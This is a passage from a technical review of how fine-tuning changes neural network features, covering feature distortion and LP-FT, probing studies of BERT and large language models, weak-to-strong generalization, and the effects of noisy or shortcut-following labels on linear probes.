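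Overfitting doesn't seem to explain fine-tuning's lower accuracy on shifted images. Kumar and colleagues chose each method's learning rate and stopping point using the shifted test images, which is normally not allowed. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for head-only training.

They also measured how far fine-tuning moved each image's features on a dataset of animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The features of familiar images moved more, as the theory predicts, but only by about 13%. In the linear network, the features of inputs at right angles to the training data don't move at all. That sharp division between changed and unchanged features doesn't carry over to a deep network.

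### Fitting the head first

If the main problem is that the head starts in the wrong place, the bound suggests training the head alone until it fits, and only then fine-tuning the whole network. Researchers call this linear probing then fine-tuning, or LP-FT. In the example, the head would reach v = 1 before fine-tuning began. The error would then be zero, so the gradient would be zero too and the features would not change.

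On the image datasets, LP-FT was about 1 point better than plain fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points better on shifted ones, for a similar amount of computation. On the animal photographs, it moved the features of both familiar and shifted images less than a tenth as far as plain fine-tuning did. Kumar and colleagues' proof that LP-FT avoids error on shifted inputs covers only perfect pretrained features, so the evidence for realistic features is experimental.

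LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) does not correct for a wrong label. If the label is 0.9, the head settles at 1.5 during linear probing and fits that label exactly. Fine-tuning then has no error to reduce, so the features stay intact and the model learns the wrong answer.

LP-FT can also fall short with correct labels if the task needs a feature that pretraining didn't supply. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study a network that has learned all the features it needs except one. Fitting the head first gives the existing features the wrong weights, to make up for the missing one. Fine-tuning then starts from that distorted head, and in their setting LP-FT doesn't bring the test error to zero. They prove that it works to update the head much faster than the features throughout training, so that the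 head keeps readjusting while the new feature develops. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and features at right angles to one another. But on the animal photographs, Kumar and colleagues had found that LP-FT did better than a higher learning rate for the head, so the best method probably depends on whether the pretrained features are already sufficient.

### When the predicted distortion doesn't appear

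The theory allows for exceptions. If the pretrained feature points in exactly the same direction as the training data, fine-tuning only rescales it, and the head can compensate. Fine-tuning can also do better than head-only training if the pretrained features are poor, because then they need to change. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with an older pretrained model whose features were worse, fine-tuning reached 96% accuracy on familiar images and 71% on shifted ones, compared with 92% and 66% for head-only training.

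The shift also has to be large for fine-tuning to do worse than head-only training. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs collected in almost the same way as the training set, CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning scored 92.3% on it, and head-only training scored 82.7%.

The theory fits less well with results from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on photographs. Its accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% on photographs but fell from 56.9% to 50.6% on sketches. This trade-off is common, but the features of images unlike the training photographs changed more than those of the photographs, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The head also started from weights based on the text of the class labels, so it already suited the task. Nam and colleagues suggest that the theory's assumptions don't hold for real models, especially that the network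 is linear and that shifted inputs are at right angles to the training data. A loss of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't by itself show that this mechanism caused it.

### What early studies of BERT found

Before Kumar and colleagues published their theory, researchers had used probes to study which layers of BERT and similar models change during fine-tuning, and whether the models still represent grammar after learning another task. These models were small by today's standards, and the tasks usually required a new, randomly initialised head.

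In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues trained BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and working out the grammatical relations between words. They then refitted probes for eight linguistic properties. Most scores fell by between 0.5 and 3 points, little more than the variation between repeated runs. The exception was a case of sharpening, in which training on correct labels for grammatical relations improved the score for the closely related task of identifying phrases by 4.35 points.

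The top layers changed most, although the grammar task altered the network from about the fourth or fifth of its 12 layers upward. Merchant and colleagues also found that BERT's representations of sentences like those in the fine-tuning data changed much more than its representations of random Wikipedia sentences, which resemble its pretraining data. This fits the idea of feature distortion, though they measured overall similarity and did not test whether one linear rule still worked for both kinds of text.

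Results for other models were less reassuring. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, probed whether three models could detect that two neighbouring words had swapped places. In the upper half of RoBERTa, accuracy rose by 5.35 points after training on grammatical acceptability and fell by 7.22 points after training on the sentiment of film reviews. This probe used the activations at the first token, which the new head also uses. When the probe averaged over all tokens instead, the gain shrank to 1.74 points, but the loss was still 4.87. The gain therefore came mostly from information moving to the first token. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the loss occurred because the information was gone or because it was only no longer linearly readable.

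Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, found that the depth of the change depended on both the model and the task. BERT usually kept its grammatical information up to layer 9. RoBERTa and XLNet began to lose it around layer 5, and probe accuracy in their upper layers fell by more than 35% for RoBERTa and more than 70% for XLNet. But the best layer in each fine-tuned model was still within 2% of the original, so probing only the top layers would have missed that the lower layers still held nearly all the information.

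*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) used small neural networks, called probes, to read a word's meaning class from BERT's activations. After fine-tuning, the original probes did worst in the top layers, but retrained probes could still recover the information, so much of the apparent damage there was drift in how BERT encoded it. In a model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, the retrained probes even did slightly better than the originals had before fine-tuning.

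### Larger language models

Large language models mostly keep their pretrained output layer during fine-tuning, so they don't start with the random head that causes distortion in Kumar and colleagues' theory. Their top layers still change most. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) ran 240 fine-tuning experiments on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion weights, none with a random head. Billa rotated the new activations to match the old ones as closely as possible before comparing them, so a pure rotation counted as no change. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, the remaining change was larger in layers closer to the output.

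One possible reason is that layers near the output receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled every update so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion. The pattern survived in 10 of 12 cases in small models where each block runs its two main steps in sequence, but in only 2 of 8 cases in small models that run those steps in parallel. The size of the updates therefore explains only part of the pattern.

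Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same pattern in models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the largest model, a similarity score between the original and fine-tuned activations (where 1 means the same geometry) stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and dropped to about 0.94 at the last layer.

The layers that fine-tuning changes most aren't necessarily the ones that most affect performance. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports that weights change more in the upper layers, but that changes in the middle layers correlate best with improvements in performance. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) describes a more direct test, which restored the original weights a few layers at a time. For four of five training sets,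 restoring the first four layers cut the model's score to between 3 and 22, while restoring any other group left it at 47 or more. Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between original and fine-tuned models, but in the example they give, accuracy changed by only a few thousandths. So the importance of the lowest layers seems to vary a lot between models or training methods.

Particular concepts can also change while activations stay similar overall. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that activations before and after fine-tuning had very high cosine similarity. But a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary, produced significantly different features for the two. The autoencoder had learned its dictionary from the original model, so it is a kind of frozen probe,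 and some of the difference could be drift.

Conversely, a concept's direction can turn noticeably without much effect on a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on four pretrained models, then applied them unchanged to versions fine-tuned as chat assistants or on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the original set of prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

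We would expect a small loss from simple geometry. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a 35° rotation would reduce the frozen probe's AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.88. AUROC fell even less in the fine-tuned models because the rotation was partly into directions along which the prompts barely vary. But the probes were imperfect from the start. On the second set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't, so they were partly detecting alarming language.

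## Evidence that weak labels can make the right concept easier to read

Fine-tuning can sharpen a model's features even when some of the labels are wrong. In one experiment at OpenAI, a large model was fine-tuned on a smaller model's flawed labels. A probe refitted to the fine-tuned model then recovered the right answers more accurately than a probe on the original model had. The experiment was small and did not establish the cause.

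### A weak teacher and a strong student

The experiment is part of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. For each language task, the small teacher model learned from true labels on half the training data, then labelled the other half for the much larger student. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on true labels to estimate its ceiling, which is how well it could do with perfect feedback.

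Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model. A student that copied its teacher exactly would recover none of it.

On 22 language datasets, students typically recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer. The proposed explanation for the recovery is that the larger student model already represents many tasks well after pretraining, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do.

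### Probing the student with true labels

If that explanation is right, the correct answers should be easy to read from the student's activations. The researchers tested this with linear probes on the final activations, just before the output layer. These are the average accuracies on some of the language datasets:

| Fine-tuning | Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probe fitted on true labels | 72% |
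| On the teacher's labels | Probe fitted on true labels | 78% |
| On true labels | The model itself | 82% |

Fine-tuning on true labels was 10 points better than probing the original model. Fine-tuning on the teacher's labels and then refitting the probe gained 6 of those 10 points:

(78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 0.6, or 60% of the gap

The published accuracies are whole numbers, so rounding alone could put the true share anywhere from 50% to 70%. This gap is measured from the probe's accuracy on the original model, so it differs from the gap between teacher and ceiling.

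The researchers had replaced each model's output layer with a linear classifier, so all three accuracies come from a linear rule applied to the final activations. The improvement from 72% to 78% must therefore come from changes in the activations.

The refitted probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. Those answers come from the same activations, so the student's readout made poor use of the improved features. The paper compares this with earlier work on shortcuts, where models that gave very biased answers still had strong linear representations of the intended concept.

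The averages could hide datasets on which the probe got worse, and the paper didn't use a frozen probe to test for drift. The final probe also needed true labels, which trainers lack for questions they can't check. The paper suggests fine-tuning on weak labels first and then using probe-based methods that also learn from weak labels, but the 78% doesn't show how well that would work.

### Grouping inputs that share a label

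One possible cause is that fine-tuning pulls together the activations of inputs with the same label and pushes different labels apart. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) measured this in five small models by sorting inputs into non-overlapping clusters that each contain only one label. If every label forms a single cluster, a linear classifier can separate them all. In the smallest model, questions of 50 types formed 399 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 afterwards, and probe accuracy rose from 68% to 84%.

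In the largest model, the labels for four of the five tasks were linearly separable before fine-tuning. A linear classifier could have fitted the data without any change to the activations, but fine-tuning still moved the activations for different labels farther apart.

Those labels were correct. For weak labels, the more useful experiment is one in which Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned the model on one set of labels and probed it for another. The probes had to identify the function of a preposition, which is one part of its meaning. The second column counts how many of the 40 function labels moved away from their nearest neighbour, and how many moved closer:

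| Fine-tuned on | Moved away / closer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.75% |
| Function | 40 / 0 | 89.58% |
| Semantic role (a similar task) | 27 / 13 | 88.53% |
| Part of speech | 0 / 40 | 83.24% |

Labels for a similar task gave a small improvement. Part-of-speech labels did harm because they put all prepositions in one group, while the function task requires telling them apart.

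Weak labels could sharpen a concept in some cases and distort it in others. If the teacher catches crashes but misses indexing errors, training should move the model's representations of crashing programs away from those of correct programs, but move its representations of programs with indexing errors closer to them. A probe's average accuracy could then rise while its accuracy on indexing errors fell. To check for this in the OpenAI experiment, we would need separate probe results for the examples the teacher labelled correctly and those it labelled incorrectly.

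The BERT results don't show what happened in much larger models. The probes were also small two-layer neural networks, so the changes in accuracy don't directly measure how well a linear rule works.

*Comparing Text Representations* (2021) offers some further support. It measured how much better a model's activations fit real labels than random ones, and fine-tuning more than doubled this difference. Models fine-tuned on one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another also fit the labels of similar datasets better than pretrained models did. So the benefit can extend to labels the model never saw, if the tasks are similar enough.

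### Moving the concept to the last layer

Another possibility is that the student already represented the concept just as well before the training, but in an earlier layer. The last layer of a pretrained language model is used to predict the next token. Information about whether an answer is right may be clear in the middle layers and then fade if it doesn't help with that prediction. When researchers replace the output layer with a classifier, that information has to be present in the last layer for the classifier to use it. Fine-tuning could then preserve it through to the last layer, and a probe there would improve even if a probe on the best layer did not.

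Mosbach and colleagues found a similar movement between tokens in RoBERTa, where most of an apparent gain came from information moving to the first token. An indirect hint about large models comes from EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with open models. Its probes on the pretrained Llama 3 8B seemed to do slightly better in the middle layers than in early or late ones. But those probes were trained on weak labels, so their accuracy also depends on how much the teacher's mistakes affected them.

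If fine-tuning had only moved the concept to another layer, a team that can probe every layer would have gained nothing from it, because the team could have read the concept from a middle layer of the original model.

### Exposure to the task

Fine-tuning might also make a concept more prominent simply because the model sees many examples of the task, whatever their labels. The OpenAI researchers tested a version of this idea on the ChatGPT preference data. Before training the student on the teacher's labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and responses. They included rejected responses and left out any indication of which ones people preferred.

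This extra step increased the share of the gap recovered by about 10–20%, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. It shows that exposure without labels can help, but there are three reasons not to apply the result directly to the rise from 72% to 78%:

- The researchers measured the student's answers and didn't probe its activations.
- The task was predicting preferences, while the probe experiment used language datasets.
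- Some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself could have taught the student what good responses look like.

Experiments with random labels give less support to the idea that any labels can help. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) fine-tuned pretrained image models on photographs with partly random labels. The more random the labels were, the more the models' representations changed, and the paper concludes that the models unlearned structure from pretraining. However, it measured the similarity of representations before and after fine-tuning, and that measurement doesn't show whether a probe could still recover the true labels.

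*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) used randomised labels to check a method that teaches language models to work out a task from examples in the prompt. Models trained on randomised labels did no better than models without the training, and sometimes worse. This comparison also measured the models' answers rather than their internal concepts.

### Controls that would identify the cause

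Three comparisons would help to separate these explanations. The table shows how a refitted probe's accuracy should change if each explanation were the whole story:

| Comparison with the original model | Grouping by label | Moving to the last layer | Exposure to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, after fine-tuning on shuffled labels | No gain | No gain | Gain |
| Last layer, after training on the task's text alone | No gain | No gain | Gain |
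| Best layer, after fine-tuning on weak labels | Gain | No gain | Gain |

All three causes could contribute, so the size of each gain also matters. The OpenAI paper doesn't include these comparisons. The image study comes closest to the first comparison, but it doesn't use the probe.

Shuffled labels could also hide a real benefit from exposure to the text. In a balanced yes-or-no task, they contradict the model on about half of the examples, and the resulting large updates can damage it. Training on the text alone avoids this problem, so it would be best to run both controls.

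To tell how much of the remaining 4 points comes from the teacher's mistakes, we would also need the accuracy of a probe refitted after fine-tuning on true labels.

There is some evidence that feature distortion wasn't also holding the student back. The researchers fitted the output layer before fine-tuning, which is meant to limit distortion, and the student's answers didn't improve. Their classifier started from the pretrained output weights for "0" and "1", so it may already have suited the task better than a randomly initialized one.

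### Results from open models

EleutherAI fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model with about a sixteenth as many weights. The student recovered part of the performance gap on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve, which confirms that students can outperform their teachers outside OpenAI's models. The study doesn't repeat the probe experiment, because EleutherAI fitted its probes to the teacher's labels before any fine-tuning.

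These probes did worse than the fine-tuned student on many datasets, although both learned from the same labels. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning improved the features, because a probe with thousands of weights can also do worse by overfitting to wrong labels.

EleutherAI also tried to improve the student by removing suspicious labels or replacing them with a probe's predictions. Neither helped consistently, and the group suggested that ordinary fine-tuning may already draw out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks. The OpenAI result suggests otherwise, since a probe fitted with true labels recovered more information about the task from the student's activations than its answers showed. Fitting such a probe on EleutherAI's students would test whether this also holds for smaller models.

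How readable a concept is before fine-tuning also seems to matter. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint, they measured how well a linear probe could predict which responses people judged more helpful or more harmless. They also trained a student, starting from each checkpoint, on labels from a model with about 1 billion weights.

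In the earliest checkpoints, the students did not outperform their teachers. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy and student accuracy rose together. Probe accuracy accounted for between 44% and 90% of the variation in student accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, and was a better predictor than the model's pretraining loss.

The link between the students' accuracy and the probe's may partly come from the method. Yao and colleagues report the students' accuracy using a linear classifier on a frozen model. If the layers below the classifier stayed fixed, the student and the probe were both linear rules on the same activations, so their accuracies should be similar. Many abilities also improve early in pretraining, so the two measures could rise together without one causing the other. The results suggest that weak labels work best when the concept is already fairly easy to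 read, but they don't show that training on those labels makes it easier to read.

### How a student can learn what its teacher missed

A student trained on weak labels could also learn a feature that its teacher doesn't have. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show how this can happen in a simple image classifier. Each artificial image contains one patch of random noise and two signals that indicate its label. Signals are either easy or hard. A hard signal can appear with a plus or a minus sign for the same label, so its effects cancel out in the linear teacher. The student, a small neural network, can learn a separate filter for each sign.

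In the simulation, 40% of the images contained only easy signals, 30% contained only hard ones and 30% contained one of each. The teacher correctly labelled every image with an easy signal and guessed on the 30% without one. Guessing right on half of those would give an accuracy of 85%, and the measured accuracy was 85.1%.

The student learned the hard signals from images that contained both easy and hard signals. The teacher used the easy signal to label these images correctly, so the student could learn which label went with the hard signal. On images with only hard signals, the right and wrong labels roughly cancelled out.

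For code, this would mean that a teacher who recognises only crashes could still help a student to recognise indexing errors, because some programs have both faults and the teacher correctly marks them as wrong. But the comparison isn't exact. The teacher in the theory guesses when it sees only a hard signal, whereas a teacher who can't see indexing errors would pass every program that had no other fault. Those labels would all teach the student that indexing errors are fine, so they wouldn't cancel out.

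In Oh and colleagues' study, the outcome also depended on the amount of data. When data is scarce, the student fits its training labels mostly by memorising the noise in each image. With 75 images, it was about as accurate as its teacher on new images. With 2,000, it still memorised the noise but learned enough about the hard signals to surpass the teacher's accuracy.

When data is abundant, the student learns the signals before it memorises the noise. With 20,000 images, it soon reached almost perfect accuracy on new images without reproducing the teacher's wrong labels. Further training lowered its accuracy to about the teacher's level or below. This is probably because correctly labelled images stop producing large updates once the student fits them, so the wrongly labelled ones dominate and cause the student to unlearn the hard signals. Oh and colleagues prove that the early improvement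 happens, but they show the later decline only in experiments.

This theory is relevant to sharpening because only the student's first layer could change, so both the improvement and the decline happened in its features. The theory predicts that a probe refitted at regular intervals during training on weak labels would first get better and then worse. The OpenAI experiment has only one probe result after fine-tuning, so it can't show whether 78% was near the peak.

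The evidence from more realistic images is modest. On altered pictures of handwritten digits, the student was 1.4 points worse than its teacher with 500 training images, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and 0.7 points better with 2,500. This matches the predicted rise and fall, but the results varied by up to 4 points between runs.

The student in this theory starts with random weights, so it gains nothing from pretraining. By contrast, Yao and colleagues prove that a randomly initialised model fails to learn a certain kind of hard concept, even from true labels. The two results rely on different assumptions about the data. Together they suggest that pretraining can be essential for hard concepts but isn't always needed for a student to outperform its teacher.

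### When the student copies the teacher's mistakes

Training rewards the student for matching the teacher, even where the teacher is wrong. In many of the OpenAI experiments, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must share the teacher's mistakes on at least 10% of examples. On the language tasks, stopping training when the student scored best on the true labels would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end.

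Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that this sets a limit on ordinary fine-tuning. In their model, the student's error is at least

[1/(1 + η)]² × (teacher's bias)² + [η/(1 + η)]² × (original model's bias)²

plus a further term that can't be negative. Here η is how strongly training holds the student near its starting point. If η is 0, the student inherits the teacher's full error, and if η is very large, it keeps its own. With η = 1 and both biases equal to 1, the error is at least 0.5. No value of η brings it to zero unless one of the two models was already unbiased.

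In an example with real models, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on pirate-style answers written by the weaker Falcon 7B. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original model listed "conduct" and "construct", but the fine-tuned model only repeated the task in pirate language. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) likewise reports that training on a weaker model's outputs can reduce a strong model's reasoning ability.

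These findings don't contradict the rise from 72% to 78%, because they concern the student's answers. A model's answers can repeat the teacher's mistakes while its activations still separate right from wrong. The student in Somerstep and colleagues' theory is also a linear regression, so it has no internal features to probe.

It is less clear what happens when the teacher's mistakes are easy to predict. Larger students in the OpenAI experiments copied fewer mistakes, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that this may not hold for future models. Its students had no particular reason to have learned how small language models go wrong, whereas future models trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones.

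To test an extreme case, the researchers added the teacher's verdict to every prompt, either "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". The student could now match its training labels by copying a word. The share of the gap it recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. A method that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers had worked well on the original tasks, but its share fell from around 80% to 4.6%.

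The researchers measured only the student's answers in this test. The student could learn to copy the verdict without sharpening or erasing its concept of truth, so training would have put little pressure on that concept either way. A probe refitted on true labels could show whether the concept was still there.

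## Random mistakes, systematic mistakes and shortcuts

Training can still move a model towards the intended concept when 20% of the labels are wrong at random. If the errors follow a pattern, an error rate of only 10% can be enough to move it towards a different concept. A calculation with class averages shows why.

### Random flips weaken the signal but don't turn it

Suppose half of a set of programs are correct and half are wrong. Their average activations are μ₊ and μ₋, and the difference μ₊ − μ₋ gives a direction for correctness. A faulty grader then flips each verdict with probability η, regardless of the program. The programs it labels "correct" now include a share η of wrong ones, and the programs it labels "wrong" include a share η of correct ones. The average activations of the two groups are

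labelled correct: (1 − η)μ₊ + ημ₋

labelled wrong: ημ₊ + (1 − η)μ₋

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(1 − 2η)(μ₊ − μ₋)

If η is 0.2, the difference shrinks to 0.6 times its original length but points in exactly the same direction. It vanishes at η = 0.5 and reverses above that. The result applies to training as well as to probes, because logistic regression that starts from zero weights takes its first step along this difference.

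The direction is exact only with unlimited data. In a finite sample, errors shrink the signal, while chance differences between the groups stay about the same size. At η = 0.2, the team would need about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many examples to estimate the direction equally well. The two classes can have different error rates without changing the direction, as long as the errors are random within each class. For example, a grader could fail 5% of correct programs and pass 30% of wrong ones.

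### Labels that follow a shortcut

Now suppose the grader looks only at variable names and passes every program with long ones. We can give each program two coordinates, one that is +1 for correct code and −1 for wrong code, and another that is +1 for long names and −1 for short ones. The coordinates match on 90% of programs, so their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and 10% of the labels are wrong.

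Every program labelled "correct" has a second coordinate of 1. Of these programs, 90% really are correct, so the first coordinate averages 0.8. The group's average is therefore (0.8, 1), the other group's is (−0.8, −1), and the learned direction is proportional to (0.8, 1). It is tilted towards the shortcut:

| Labels | Wrong labels | Learned direction | Angle from the concept | Verdict when the features disagree |
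|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | (1, 0.8) | 39° | Right |
| Random flips | 20% | 0.6 × (1, 0.8) | 39° | Right |
| Follow the shortcut | 10% | (0.8, 1) | 51° | Wrong |

Even correct labels produce some tilt toward long names, because long names are more common among correct programs. But correctness has the larger weight, so it determines whether a program passes. With the shortcut labels, a correct program with short names scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and fails.

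A fitting method that accounts for the correlation between the two features, such as linear regression, would make the shortcut problem worse. With correct labels, linear regression removes the tilt and gives (1, 0), but with shortcut labels it gives (0, 1), which is at a right angle to the concept.

In real activations, a shortcut may also account for more of the variation than the concept does. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, with correct labels, the same correlation of 0.8 and a shortcut coordinate five times as large. A larger feature needs a smaller weight to produce the same score, and probe training usually favours small weights. When there were enough noise coordinates, the probes used the shortcut for most examples and the noise to fit the exceptions.

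Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It brought accuracy close to 100%, even on the exceptions, when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. But it relies on the probe's labels being right. In the variable-name example, whitening would give the same (0, 1) as regression.

### Language models trained on flipped labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a test of random flips on three language models. The models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative, and these are their accuracies on correctly labelled test reviews:

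| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The factor 1 − 2η would be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three levels of noise. Accuracy held up fairly well at 20% and fell most at 40%, which is what we would expect if the models had to find a weaker signal in the same direction. (Llama-2's rise at 30% suggests that the results vary somewhat between runs.)

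Compared with fine-tuning on correct labels, fine-tuning with flipped labels changed the activations mainly in the layers that held the most information about the task. The activations changed even for reviews that the model still classified correctly. These changes don't by themselves show that the concept is harder to recover.

### The same error rate, with different results

Refitting a probe on trusted labels is a more direct test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, trained networks on noisy labels and then used a small set of clean labels to fit a linear model to their hidden features. In one task, a network had to find the largest number of connections any node in a graph has, and Li and colleagues added a random amount, averaging 10, to every training label. The network's own answers were far off because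 its readout had learned the offset, but its features were still good enough for the refitted linear model to have an average error below 5%.

Their image experiments compare different kinds of error at the same rate. They used DivideMix, a training method that treats suspicious labels as missing. One dataset had 100 categories, and Li and colleagues corrupted 80% of its labels in one of two ways:

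| Corrupted labels | Network's own accuracy | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn at random | 59.6% | 60.9% |
| Changed to the next category in the list | 0.2% | 76.1% |

If most pictures of apples are labeled as the next category, the network can still learn to group apples together under the wrong name. Almost all its answers are wrong, but a probe trained on a few correct labels can correct the names. The systematic errors harmed the features less than the random ones because they kept the categories separate.

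Systematic errors do much more harm if they follow a different feature. In another dataset, the right answer was the position of a pink pixel in a photograph, and the wrong labels gave the object in it instead. With 80% of labels redrawn at random, a probe on a convolutional network (a design that suits object recognition) recovered the pixel's position perfectly. When 50% of labels followed the object, the probe was still 99.99% accurate, but at 75% its accuracy fell to 15.0%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

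The sharp drop may partly come from DivideMix, which may treat the correct labels as likely errors once most labels follow the object. The type of network also mattered. When 75% of labels followed the object, a probe on a simpler network without convolutions still found the pixel every time. Li and colleagues conclude that wrong labels damage features most when the wrong rule is easier for the network to learn than the right one.

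### What happens when the model memorises the errors

With enough training, a network can memorise randomly flipped labels. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tracked this memorisation in image networks. They gave 20% to 80% of the training images a randomly drawn label and usually trained until the network fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones.

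Accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose early, peaked and fell as the networks memorised their training data. The accuracy of probes on the best layers also fell after the peak, but usually by less, and it levelled off at a higher value. So part of the late damage was in how the networks used the information in those layers. In most of the networks, Ketha and Ramaswamy repaired some of this damage without further training, by replacing the output weights with the probe's directions. This didn't work for ResNet-18, the most modern network they tested.

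Ketha and Ramaswamy built these probes from the same corrupted data, without trusted labels. Their linear probe takes the main direction of each labelled group's activations, so random errors can largely cancel out, much as they do in the calculation with averages. A logistic regression probe is trained to fit every label, including the wrong ones, and its accuracy fell along with the network's own on at least one or two layers of most networks. A team that fits its probe to noisy labels could therefore mistake the probe's memorisation for damage to the model.

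High probe accuracy can also be misleading. At high noise levels, a more flexible probe on the early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 was more accurate than the network itself ever became during training. That accuracy came from information in the images that survives random weights, not from anything the network had learned.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. With correct labels, such networks learn weights that rise and fall in regular waves, so Liu and Lu knew what the right rule should look like inside a network. They trained networks with 80% wrong labels, then kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights. The filtered network was almost perfect on new sums, so the original network had learned the rule despite the wrong labels. The discarded part of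 the weights held most of the memorised errors, which the original network's output had mixed with the rule.

This is strong evidence that memorisation can hide a concept without erasing it, though the filter works only because the solution to this task is known. A more general method of separating the neurons did not recover as much.

Researchers often recommend stopping training early because networks usually learn the general pattern before they memorise the exceptions. In Liu and Lu's experiments, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones in the first steps. The same happened with handwritten digits. Their explanation is that wrong labels can produce larger updates when each step uses the whole dataset, so the usual order may depend on how the network is trained.

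### Retraining only the last layer

With shortcuts, much of the evidence comes from datasets where every label is correct but an irrelevant feature usually agrees with it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether networks trained on such data still learn the intended concept. They used four main datasets:

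- *Waterbirds* asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, with only 240 exceptions among 4,795 training images.
- *CelebA* asks whether a person has blond hair. Blond men make up only 1% of the images.
- *MultiNLI* asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words are more common in contradictions.
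- *CivilComments* asks whether an online comment is toxic. The shortcut is whether the comment mentions a group, such as women or Muslims.

Their main measure is worst-group accuracy. They divide the test data by label and shortcut (for example, waterbirds on land) and report the accuracy for whichever group the model handles worst. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the full training data.
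2. Remove the final layer and keep all the others fixed.
3. Take held-out data and balance it, by keeping everything from the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the network's features on this balanced data, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the fit with ten different balanced samples, average the weights and use them as the new final layer.

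The new layer is a refitted linear probe with trusted labels, and the balancing makes the shortcut useless for predicting them. It greatly improved the worst group's accuracy:

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
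| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

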